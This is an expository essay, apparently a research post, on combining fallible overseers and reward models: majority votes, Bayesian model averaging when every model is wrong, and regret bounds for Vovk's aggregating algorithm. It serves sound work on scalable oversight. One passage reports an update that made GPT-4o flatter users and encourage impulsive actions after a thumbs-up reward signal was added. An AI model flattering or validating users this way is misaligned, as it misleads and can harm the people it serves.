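# Combining fallible overseers and reward models when none of them is correct

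## Overseers, reward models and what it means that none is right

Developers train and test AI systems by having overseers judge the systems' outputs. An overseer may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a second AI system that grades the first, or a reward model, which is a model that has learned from people's preferences to give any answer a numerical score. Each overseer is sometimes wrong, meaning that its verdict differs from the ground truth, which is the correct verdict whether or not anyone can observe it. A developer with several overseers needs an aggregator, a rule that combines their verdicts into one, but no overseer can serve as the standard for correcting the rest.

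Developers need more than one overseer because each covers only part of what matters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves, and OpenAI concedes that "each one has its quirks." Some tasks also require more expertise than any one specialist has. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to estimate an AI system's performance from complementary labels, which only require a specialist to rule out an option.

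A further reason is that AI systems may become more capable than the people who check them. As Ansh points out in a LessWrong post, machine learning normally relies on a labeler who is more capable than the model, and labels become a weaker guide as the model surpasses the labeler. This problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposed methods try to strengthen the overseer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several, including splitting a hard evaluation into pieces that people can check and having an AI system give feedback according to written principles.

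Bowman and colleagues also tested whether people could do better by consulting an unreliable AI assistant. They chose tasks that specialists can do but that neither unaided participants nor the AI systems of the day could. Participants who consulted the assistant by chat did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had specialists' answers to score against, and a developer facing a superhuman system would not. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

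### Reward models

Reward models, on the other hand, are in routine use. They are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method whose basic version has three steps, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

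The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a judge prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. To build the model, developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and tune it to give high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared directly with a 3 from another.

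A reward model can also be used without training the language model further. In best-of-K selection, the system generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both uses, the score only stands in for quality, because the reward model's training data record which answer somebody picked rather than how good it was. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and optimizing hard for a proxy can raise the score while the answers stop improving or get worse.

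### Three ways to be wrong

Overseers fail in different ways, and an aggregator can do much more about some failures than others.

Random error varies from one judgment to the next. A tired rater, for example, might misread an answer today but judge it correctly tomorrow. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) retells the classic demonstration that averaging removes this kind of error, a weight-guessing contest that Francis Galton analyzed in 1907. Some 800 men paid a small fee to guess the dressed weight of an ox, and 787 of the guesses were valid. The men varied in skill, but they were competing for a prize and so had reason to keep their guesses private, which makes it plausible that their errors were independent. The mean guess was close to the true weight, and in this instance closer than the median, which Galton favored.

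Systematic bias is error that consistently leans in the same direction. For example, AI judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, and asking such a judge the same question repeatedly does not remove this bias. People have biases too, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied them in scalable oversight. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data have low noise and high bias. If that is right, averaging over more human raters helps more than collecting more labels from one AI judge.

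An overseer can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks were a fair record of what users liked in the moment, which was not necessarily what was good for them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

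OpenAI also combined several verdicts when it decided to release the update, and that went wrong too. Automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the good results, then began withdrawing the update within days. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so more evaluations of the same kind would only have added verdicts in favor of release.

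The line between a bias and a wrong target is blurry in practice. One rough test is whether adjusting the scores would fix the problem. A developer who knows that a judge favors long answers can subtract points for length, but no such adjustment turns a record of what users enjoy into a record of what helps them.

### Three overseers and a vote

In the simplest case, overseers make only random errors. Suppose overseers A, B and C answer the same yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. A is right on 80% of the questions, B on 79% and C on 78%. Their errors are independent, so A being wrong on a question doesn't change the chance that B is wrong on it. The aggregator takes a majority vote, which is right whenever at least two of the three overseers are.

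| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.78 | 0.493 |
| A and B only | 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.22 | 0.139 |
| A and C only | 0.80 × 0.21 × 0.78 | 0.131 |
| B and C only | 0.20 × 0.79 × 0.78 | 0.123 |
| Majority right | sum | 0.886 |

On a thousand questions, A makes about 200 mistakes and the majority vote makes about 114. The vote therefore makes far fewer mistakes than the best overseer, even though each overseer is wrong about a fifth of the time. If yes and no are equally common, and each overseer is as accurate on one as on the other, no rule that uses only the three verdicts does better than this vote. A is slightly more reliable than B and C, but not by enough to outweigh them when they both disagree with it. All of this assumes that the overseers make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same questions, the gain shrinks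 or disappears.

### When the truth is not on the list

Statisticians use the term realizability for the assumption that one model in a set of candidates is exactly right, where each model is a complete account of how the data arise. If none of the overseers is correct, this assumption fails. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), realizability means that a Bayesian gives the true environment nonzero probability before seeing any data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define it for forecasting as the assumption that the set contains the true distribution of outcomes given the inputs.

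A set of candidates is misspecified when none of them matches the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) states this condition using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. In a misspecified set, even the closest candidate has a divergence from the truth above zero, and collecting more data does not change that.

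In the three-overseer example, "the right answer is whatever A says" is a candidate, and A's first mistake refutes it. Under a softer candidate, the right answer matches A's with probability 80%, whatever B and C say. That figure is correct as a long-run average, but the model is still false, because A is right about 98% of the time when all three overseers agree and only about 23% of the time when B and C both disagree with A. The pattern of agreement carries information that no candidate built on a single overseer includes.

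How much the analyst knows about the missing truth also matters. Following a classification by Bernardo and Smith, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish three settings:

- **M-closed:** the true model is on the list, and the analyst does not know which one it is.
- **M-complete:** the true model exists but is off the list, and the analyst works with the list because it is easier to compute with or to explain.
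- **M-open:** the analyst knows that the true model is off the list and cannot write it down.

Clarke and Yao use a stricter sense of M-open, in which a true model need not exist. Their example is the complete works of Shakespeare treated as a string of letters, since no analysis of it would produce a 155th sonnet. Under Yao and colleagues' definitions, the toy panel is M-complete for anyone who knows the three accuracies and that the panel members are independent, because that person can write down the whole process. A developer with real overseers knows neither and is in the M-open setting.

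*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the main objection to Bayesian averaging in the M-open setting is the awkwardness of giving prior probabilities to models known to be false. The survey also records the reply that an average over a rich set of models can approximate a truth outside the set. That approximation may not stay good, since with enough data the Bayesian weights settle on the single closest model.

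We have a specific reason to doubt realizability when the system being observed is another capable agent. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a learner can have the truth among its hypotheses only if it is more expressive than its environment, and that this condition fails once the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. An overseer judging a system more capable than itself has the same problem as Alice, or a worse one.

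The usual response is an agnostic guarantee, under which a method does nearly as well as the best member of a given class, with no assumptions about the environment. Kosoy and Pathak warn that such guarantees are hard to get outside supervised learning, especially for large classes. A panel of overseers is a small class, so it avoids the added difficulty of large ones.

### Loss and regret

To state an agnostic guarantee one needs a way to keep score. In round $t$ the aggregator gives a verdict $p_t$ and the ground truth is $y_t$. The loss is a number that says how bad that verdict was:

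$$\ell_t = \ell(p_t, y_t).$$

For yes/no verdicts the natural choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For verdicts that are probabilities, a common choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance, on a day when it rained, loses −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The cumulative loss adds up the rounds:

$$L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

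If the data may be anything at all, no one can promise a small cumulative loss, because the questions might be coin flips. Foster and Rakhlin give this as the reason for turning to a relative measure. Write $L_T^{(k)}$ for the cumulative loss of overseer $k$ on the same rounds. The regret is

$$R_T = L_T - \min_k L_T^{(k)},$$

the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best single overseer, which one can identify only afterwards. In the three-overseer example, an aggregator that copied A throughout would have a regret of about zero after a thousand questions. The majority vote would have a regret of about −86. Low regret against the best single overseer is therefore a modest achievement when the overseers' errors are independent, and a more valuable one when a single overseer is far better than the rest and nobody knows which.

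### What a guarantee has to specify

"Low regret" means little until four things are fixed.

A learner's performance can be compared with that of the best single overseer or with that of the best fixed weighting of all of them, which is harder to match. Kosoy and Pathak use a different benchmark, for the case where each hypothesis describes only part of the environment. They compare the learner with the best result that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, whatever happens in the parts it leaves open.

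An aggregator can update every overseer's record if it receives the right answer after each round, but it often receives less feedback than that. Foster and Rakhlin use the example of a doctor, who sees the effect of the prescribed treatment but never the effects of the alternatives. A developer who can afford to consult only one overseer per question has a similar problem. For many questions about AI output, the aggregator never receives the right answer.

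The questions may come from a fixed process, drift over time, or respond to the aggregator's own behavior. The last case is the worst, and it matters for oversight because training a model against its overseers changes the answers they have to judge. The theory of prediction with expert advice allows for this case. In the version that Clarke and Chanda describe in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data* (2025), experts announce forecasts, a forecaster combines them, and the outcome may then come from any mechanism, random or not. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses that the standard guarantee holds for any set of experts, even if none of them is good.

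A guarantee may hold in expectation over the aggregator's own random choices, with high probability, or on every possible sequence. Even a guarantee for every sequence only limits the total regret over all rounds, so it can allow one disastrous verdict among many good ones. Similarly, the vote's 88.6% accuracy doesn't identify the 114 questions it gets wrong.

### Two ways to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging treats each overseer as a hypothesis about where right answers come from, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis as right answers become known. It then averages the overseers' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

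Regret-minimizing expert aggregation treats the overseers as advisers and does not assume that any of them is the true model. It lowers an adviser's weight as that adviser's losses grow, and the learning rate sets how fast. The goal is a total loss close to that of the best adviser in hindsight.

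## What Bayesian model averaging does when every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging starts by giving each model $k$ a prior weight $\pi_k$. For each question $t$ the model assigns a probability $p_k(y_t \mid x_t)$ to the right answer $y_t$, given whatever the aggregator can see, $x_t$. Here $x_t$ is the set of overseers' verdicts. Once someone reveals the right answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to it, then rescales the weights to sum to one. After $n$ questions the posterior weights are

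$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_j \pi_j \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_j(y_t \mid x_t)},$$

and the forecast for the next question is the weighted average $\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x_{n+1})$.

Suppose the panel's overseers A, B and C are right on 80%, 79% and 78% of questions and make their mistakes independently, and the analyst models each as 80% reliable. Under model A, A's verdict is right with probability 0.8, whatever B and C say. Models B and C treat their own overseers the same way. A correct verdict multiplies the weight of an overseer's model by 0.8 and a wrong one by 0.2, so each additional correct answer A has over B multiplies the odds favoring model A over model B by four.

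The weights start at one third each, so the averaged forecast always favors the majority's answer. The aggregator therefore starts out matching the majority vote, which is right 88.6% of the time. If only A gets the first question right, A's weight rises to two thirds, and the forecast favors A's answer even when B and C both disagree. The same happens whenever one overseer is a single correct answer ahead of both others, so the aggregator matches the majority vote only while the top two are tied.

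### Why the weights pile up on one model

The logarithm of the odds between two models is a running sum:

$$\ln\frac{w_j}{w_k} = \ln\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_k} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_j(y_t \mid x_t)}{p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

The average size of each new term depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each model from the process that produces the answers. If $p^*$ is the true probability, the divergence of model $k$ is

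$$D_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_k(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the extra log loss per question that a forecaster suffers by using model $k$ instead of the truth. The average term in the sum is $D_k - D_j$. If the questions are independent draws from a fixed process, the log odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to $n$, and the odds themselves grow exponentially. The prior only adds a constant, which the sum eventually swamps. The model with the smallest divergence ends up with all the weight, and nothing in the argument requires that smallest divergence to be zero.

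For three fixed models this follows from the law of large numbers, but richer sets of models need more care. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several models, and gave an example in which the weights inside that set never settle. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior gathers near the closest model even in infinite-dimensional sets, provided that the prior puts enough weight near that model and the set is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed by example that it is not enough for the prior to give some weight to every neighborhood of the closest model, although statisticians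 often require only the corresponding condition when the truth is on the list.

### Closest is not the same as most useful

Sometimes the closest model is what the user wants. Kleijn and van der Vaart give conditions under which a Bayesian estimate of a curve converges to the true curve, even though the statistician wrongly assumes that the errors around it follow a normal distribution. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in the first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, remark that the closest model is often of no interest in itself, and that it matters when it happens to be good at some other task the user cares about.

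Bayes' rule can favor the less accurate overseer. Suppose one overseer is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure, while another is right 80% of the time and claims 80%. The overconfident overseer has an average log loss of about 0.69, because each mistake has a log loss of 6.9, while the modest one averages about 0.50. Bayes' rule will therefore give all the weight to the modest overseer. A developer who only needs yes/no verdicts would prefer the overconfident one, because it makes half as many mistakes.

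Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If A mostly errs by approving harmful code and B mostly errs by rejecting harmless code, a developer may prefer B even though A is right slightly more often. The posterior will still move toward A, because the likelihood in the panel example penalizes both kinds of mistake equally.

### Minka's circles

Even when accuracy is all that matters, the closest single model may be much worse than a combination. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) gives an example with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each of three hypotheses says that the o's are the points inside a different one of the circles. All three hypotheses are false, but an equally weighted vote among them classifies every point correctly.

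With little training data, Bayesian model averaging is close to this vote. The circles are not placed quite symmetrically, so the topmost one fits the data slightly better than the other two. As the training set grows, the posterior weight shifts to that circle, which moves the average away from the vote and lowers accuracy on fixed test data.

Pedro Domingos had found that Bayesian averaging did worst among several combination methods on benchmark data, and had suggested that it might be flawed. Minka replied that it was never a method for combining models. The calculation assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data, and the weights are spread out only because it is uncertain which one. Minka calls this "soft model selection". As more data reduce that uncertainty, the weight concentrates on a single hypothesis. Any difference in error rates is enough, and Minka notes that even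 with rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight ends up on the second hypothesis.

### The three overseers under Bayes' rule

The panel has the same structure as the circles. The table gives each model's average log loss and its divergence from the truth when the analyst treats every overseer as 80% reliable, both in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). As before, yes and no are equally common, and each overseer is equally accurate on both.

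| Forecaster | Share of right verdicts | Average log loss | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.500 | 0.199 |
| Model B | 79% | 0.514 | 0.213 |
| Model C | 78% | 0.528 | 0.227 |
| True process | 88.6% | 0.301 | 0 |

All three models are far from the truth, and their distances from it differ only slightly. Bayes' rule compares the models only with one another, so their posterior weights depend on these small differences and not on how far all three are from the truth.

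The gap between A and B is 0.0139 nats per question. A is right and B wrong on 16.8% of questions (0.80 × 0.21), and each such question adds ln 4, or about 1.386, to the log odds in A's favor. B is right and A wrong on 15.8% (0.20 × 0.79), and each of those subtracts the same amount. On the other 67.4%, both are right or both are wrong, and the odds don't change. The average change per question is therefore 0.010 × 1.386 = 0.0139. The standard deviation is about 0.79, nearly sixty times larger.

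The mean of the log odds grows in proportion to the number of questions, $n$, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. After 1,000 questions, the mean is 13.9 and the standard deviation is 25.0. The mean is only 0.55 standard deviations above zero, so by the normal approximation the odds favor A about 71% of the time.

The posterior is usually near-certain despite this doubt. In about 87% of runs, either A or B holds more than 99% of the weight they share, and in about a quarter of those runs it is B, the less accurate overseer. In the other 13%, the log odds lie between −4.6 and 4.6, which means that neither overseer is more than three correct answers ahead. It would take about 17,600 questions to have a 99% chance that A is ahead.

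If two overseers have the error rates in Minka's example, 20% and 19.99%, and make independent mistakes, it takes roughly 170 million questions before the better one is ahead with 99% probability. But after only 1,000 questions, one of them already has more than 99% of their joint weight in about 84% of runs, and it is almost equally likely to be either one.

Abandoning the majority vote does more harm here than picking the wrong overseer. Following A instead of the majority vote adds about 86 mistakes per thousand questions, and following B instead of A adds about ten more. After 1,000 questions, one overseer is strictly ahead of both others in about 97% of runs, and the aggregator copies it. By then, the aggregator's accuracy has dropped from 88.6% to just under 80%.

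The forecasts are also badly calibrated. Every model on the list gives its favored answer a probability of 80%, so no average of their forecasts can go higher. But when A, B and C all agree, they are right about 98% of the time. Giving B and C their true accuracies of 79% and 78% would not fix this, and would only shrink the gap between A and B from 0.0139 to 0.0136.

### Overconfident weights

Biologists saw the same behavior when they used Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees. Posterior probabilities for trees are often close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same data support trees that cannot all be correct. To explain this, Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens in large datasets when two models have the same divergence from the truth, and found three kinds of behavior.

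| Relation between the two models | Posterior probability of either model in large datasets | Yang and Zhu's label |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, or overlapping at their best fit | Settles on one sensible value, such as 1/2 | Good |
| Distinct, but converging on the same predictions as data accumulate | Varies from dataset to dataset like a random draw | Bad |
| Equally wrong and making different predictions | Close to 0 in half of datasets and close to 1 in the other half | Ugly |

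Their simplest example of the ugly case is a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6, so the two are equally wrong. With equal priors, the posterior odds on the first model after $x$ heads in $n$ tosses are $(0.4/0.6)^{2x-n}$. Both models keep a posterior probability between 1% and 99% only if $x$ is within five of an even split. This happens 27% of the time with 1,000 tosses and less than 1% of the time with a million. More data therefore makes the posterior more likely to strongly favor one model, even though neither is closer to the truth.

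The panel of overseers is closer to a variant in which the models have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6. The first model is less wrong and will be favored given enough tosses. After 1,000 tosses, though, the worse model has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and this happens in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." They found the same pattern in simulated DNA sequences, where the correct tree was among the candidates but the assumed model of evolution was wrong. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree got a posterior above 99% in 16.6% of datasets.

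It isn't obvious what the posterior should do when every candidate is false. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proposes two standards for two candidates that are equally far from the truth. The stronger standard requires their posterior probabilities to approach one half each. The weaker requires only that the chance of either receiving a very high probability, say above 0.9, shrink to zero. Bayesian updating fails both. Suppose an agent believes a fair coin is biased but doesn't know in which direction or by how much. As tosses accumulate, the agent's probability that the coin favors heads becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 in a tenth of cases. If the agent also rules out small biases, that probability goes to 0 or 1.

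Autzen adds that Bayesian inference has "a much more benign face" when the candidates are at different distances from the truth, because the posterior then concentrates on the closest one. That is correct in the limit of infinite data, but convergence can be slow, as with the 17,600 questions needed to separate A from B.

With real data, nobody knows which model is closest to the truth, but one can still check whether a different sample would give the same confident posterior. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues did this in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one and repeating the analysis on each. One of their examples compared nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, one of which had a published posterior probability of 0.99. Some version exceeded 0.99 in 35% of 1,000 bootstrap samples, but which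 one did so varied among five versions. Another example was a brain-imaging study of 25 people, in which the posterior probability that sound entered through one particular region was 1.00. A non-negligible share of the bootstrap samples gave equally conclusive support to another region.

Oelrich and colleagues also derived the variance of the log odds between two linear regression models. This variance is large when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate the noise in the data.

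The first of these conditions is awkward for anyone assembling a panel, because the posterior is most erratic when the overseers' mistakes fall on different questions, which is also when a vote among them is most useful. In the A and B calculation, the odds move only on the 32.6% of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If B instead repeated all of A's mistakes and made mistakes on another 1% of questions, the average step would still be 0.0139, but no question would move the odds toward B, and the posterior would quickly concentrate on A, the better overseer. Yang and Zhu report the same for coins. When both models err in the same direction, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42 for a fair coin, the less wrong one dominates without the erratic phase.

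### When the posterior avoids the best model

In all these examples, the posterior eventually moves toward the best single model. But the published version of Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017) describes an experiment in which the posterior moved away from the best model for a long time.

The task was linear regression, predicting a number $Y$ from a list of variables. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged over 51 models, which used from 0 to 50 of the variables, with standard priors. Every model assumed that the noise in $Y$ has the same variance everywhere. This was true in the first run, where $Y$ was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with a variance of 1/40.

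For the misspecified run, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they set all the variables and $Y$ to zero. On tails, they generated the point as before but with twice the noise variance. The average noise variance was still 1/40, and the true relationship between $Y$ and the variables was still on the list. The best model used the first four variables with the correct coefficients. It was closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, made the smallest squared errors, and correctly predicted how large those errors would be on average.

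Bayesian averaging performed very well when the noise assumption held. When it failed, the posterior put most of its weight on models with far more than four variables, and the predictions had large squared errors, larger than the posterior implied. The method recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed even more data when the list included models with up to 100 variables, although the added models did not help with either dataset.

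The points at zero cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the line that the method should learn. They have no noise, and no single model can fit them well without also predicting too little noise elsewhere. A mixture of many complicated models can, because those models make nearly the same prediction at zero and very different ones away from it, so their average prediction is narrow at zero and spread out elsewhere. This reduces log loss on the easy points so much that the mixture gets closer to the truth than the best single model, even though each model in it is far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the mixture had lower total log loss than the best single model until about 100 data points. By about 90 points, its lead was so large that it would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$ if the models and prior had been right.

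The Bayesian mixture satisfies a regret bound in log loss, and here it did better than the bound requires. But Grünwald and van Ommen measured squared error, and a mixture that lies outside the set of models can have both a small log loss and a large squared error.

This failure is worse than the collapse in the panel, where the aggregator loses the benefit of the vote but keeps A's 80% accuracy. In the regression experiment, the user would have done better by choosing the best single model, but the posterior did not favor that model. A developer who scores overseers by log loss and then acts on their yes/no verdicts should not assume that a good log loss means accurate verdicts.

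It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen", and they stress that the experiments suggest but do not prove that the posterior would never recover with an unlimited list of variables. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were slightly noisy. They also cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide that found the effect in temperature records from Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London. A panel of three fixed overseers can't get stuck in this way, because the law of large numbers eventually corrects the posterior when the list is so short. The risk is greater when the candidates are flexible, for example when an analyst fits many parameters to each overseer while also learning the weights.

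### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept all these results and deny that they count against Bayes' rule. The rule gives the right conclusion from its assumptions, and here the assumptions were false. Yang and Zhu describe this position as treating the polarized posteriors as "user error", because the user left out the true model. Minka's remedy is to assume that some linear combination of the hypotheses produced the data, rather than a single one, and to put a prior on the combinations. In the circles example, Bayesian updating on this larger set converges to the uniform vote.

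The remedy also works for the panel. The analyst can drop the three models and assign an unknown probability of "yes" to each possible pattern of verdicts. Three overseers produce only eight patterns, so the analyst has eight probabilities to learn from the revealed answers. If the questions come from a fixed process, the true model is now among those the analyst considers, and the analyst will learn through Bayes' rule that the majority is usually right and that a unanimous panel is right about 98% of the time. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the overseers make mistakes independently.

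I think the reply is correct as far as it goes, but it concedes a good deal.

A posterior weight of 99% on A means that if one of the three models is true, there is a 99% chance that it is A's. This is not the probability that A is the best overseer, and it doesn't measure how good the three models are, since the weights look just as decisive when all three are false.

To find that out, the analyst has to compare the forecasts with what happened, which is not part of the updating. Autzen adopts the term "humble Bayesian" for someone who does this routinely. In the panel, 200 questions would be enough. The overseers agree on about half of the questions, and the averaged forecast gives them an 80% chance of being right when they agree. The analyst would therefore expect about 80 of the 100 unanimous verdicts to be correct and would see about 98, a difference of more than four standard deviations.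 The same 200 questions would provide very little evidence about whether A is better than B.

We can know that every model on the list is wrong without knowing of a better one. Yang and Zhu point out that biologists have refined their models of evolution for three decades and still get spurious certainty. They argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a defect in a method of inference. In the coin example, one can add a fair coin to the list. The equivalent for evolutionary trees is to add a tree in which several species split off at the same moment, which may not be biologically plausible.

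Ten overseers can produce 1,024 patterns of yes-or-no verdicts, most of them rare, so the analyst would need a great many cases with known answers to learn a separate probability for each pattern. Any simplifying assumption, such as independent mistakes or a fixed weight for each overseer, makes it possible again that none of the models being averaged is correct.

In a blog post on *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Gelman (2024) writes that for a handful of separate models, methods that choose weights by predictive performance seem to work much better than Bayesian model averaging, while for models with continuous parameters, full Bayesian inference is usually satisfactory. But he adds that one can embed separate models in a continuous family, or split a continuous family into separate models, and that no theory yet explains when to switch from one approach to the other.

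## The aggregating algorithm and its regret bound

A developer who doubts every model of the overseers can give up on finding the true one and pursue the more modest goal of keeping total loss close to that of the best overseer. The central result of prediction with expert advice bounds how much the aggregator's total loss can exceed the best overseer's, for every possible sequence of questions.

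### A repeated game

*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) describes the setting as a game played over many rounds. In each round, the overseers announce their verdicts, and the aggregator sees them before announcing its own. The right answer is then revealed, and the aggregator and every overseer incur a loss.

The answers may come from an opponent who knows the aggregator's method and picks whichever answer is worst for it, and the overseers may all copy one another. A guarantee for this game therefore can't depend on any overseer being right or on their mistakes being independent. The only assumption in the aggregator's favor is that it learns the right answer after every round.

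### The algorithm

Vovk's aggregating algorithm gives each overseer $k$ an initial weight $\pi_k$, with the weights summing to one. Overseer $k$'s weight at the start of round $t$ is $w_{t,k}$, its verdict in that round is $p_{t,k}$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Each round has four steps.

1. The overseers announce their verdicts.
2. For every possible answer $y$, the aggregator computes a mixed loss,

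$$m_t(y) = -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_k w_{t,k}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(p_{t,k},\, y)}.$$

3. The aggregator announces a verdict $p_t$ whose loss is no larger than the mixed loss, whatever the answer turns out to be: $\ell(p_t, y) \le m_t(y)$ for every $y$.
4. Once the right answer $y_t$ is known, the aggregator multiplies each overseer's weight by $e^{-\eta\, \ell(p_{t,k},\, y_t)}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one.

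The mixed loss is an average of the overseers' losses that leans toward the smaller ones. It always lies between the smallest loss and their weighted average. It is close to the weighted average when the learning rate is near zero, and close to the smallest loss when the learning rate is very high.

Step 3 is called the substitution step because a single verdict replaces the whole weighted panel. It is the only step that can fail. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if a suitable verdict exists for every set of weights and every set of overseers' verdicts. Orabona (2019) stresses in *Online Learning* that the aggregator has to choose its verdict before it knows the answer, so the same verdict has to work for every possible answer.

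The substituted verdict is not always the weighted average. Suppose three overseers with equal weights put the probability of "yes" at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the answer, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. With $\eta = 2$, one forecast that always works is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_t(0) - m_t(1)}{2},$$

which here comes to 0.590.

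| | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss | 0.173 | 0.354 |
| Loss of the plain average, 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Loss of the substituted forecast, 0.590 | 0.168 | 0.349 |

The plain average does slightly better if the answer is yes, but its loss exceeds the mixed loss if the answer is no. The substituted forecast's loss stays below the mixed loss in both cases.

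### Why the bound holds

Let $L_t^{(k)}$ be overseer $k$'s total loss after $t$ rounds, and define

$$W_t = \sum_k \pi_k\, e^{-\eta L_t^{(k)}}.$$

Before the first round, every total loss is zero and $W_0 = 1$. Step 4 makes each weight equal to $\pi_k e^{-\eta L_{t-1}^{(k)}} / W_{t-1}$, so the mixed loss at the right answer is a difference of logarithms:

$$m_t(y_t) = -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \frac{\ln W_{t-1} - \ln W_t}{\eta}.$$

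When one adds these up over all rounds, everything cancels except the two ends, and the total is $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln W_T$. Since $W_T$ is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as the term for any one overseer $i$. The aggregator's loss never exceeds the mixed loss, so

$$L_T \;\le\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln W_T \;\le\; L_T^{(i)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

The whole proof uses no probabilities for the answers, so it makes no assumption about them that could turn out to be false. The last term also doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the bound is the same after a million questions as after ten.

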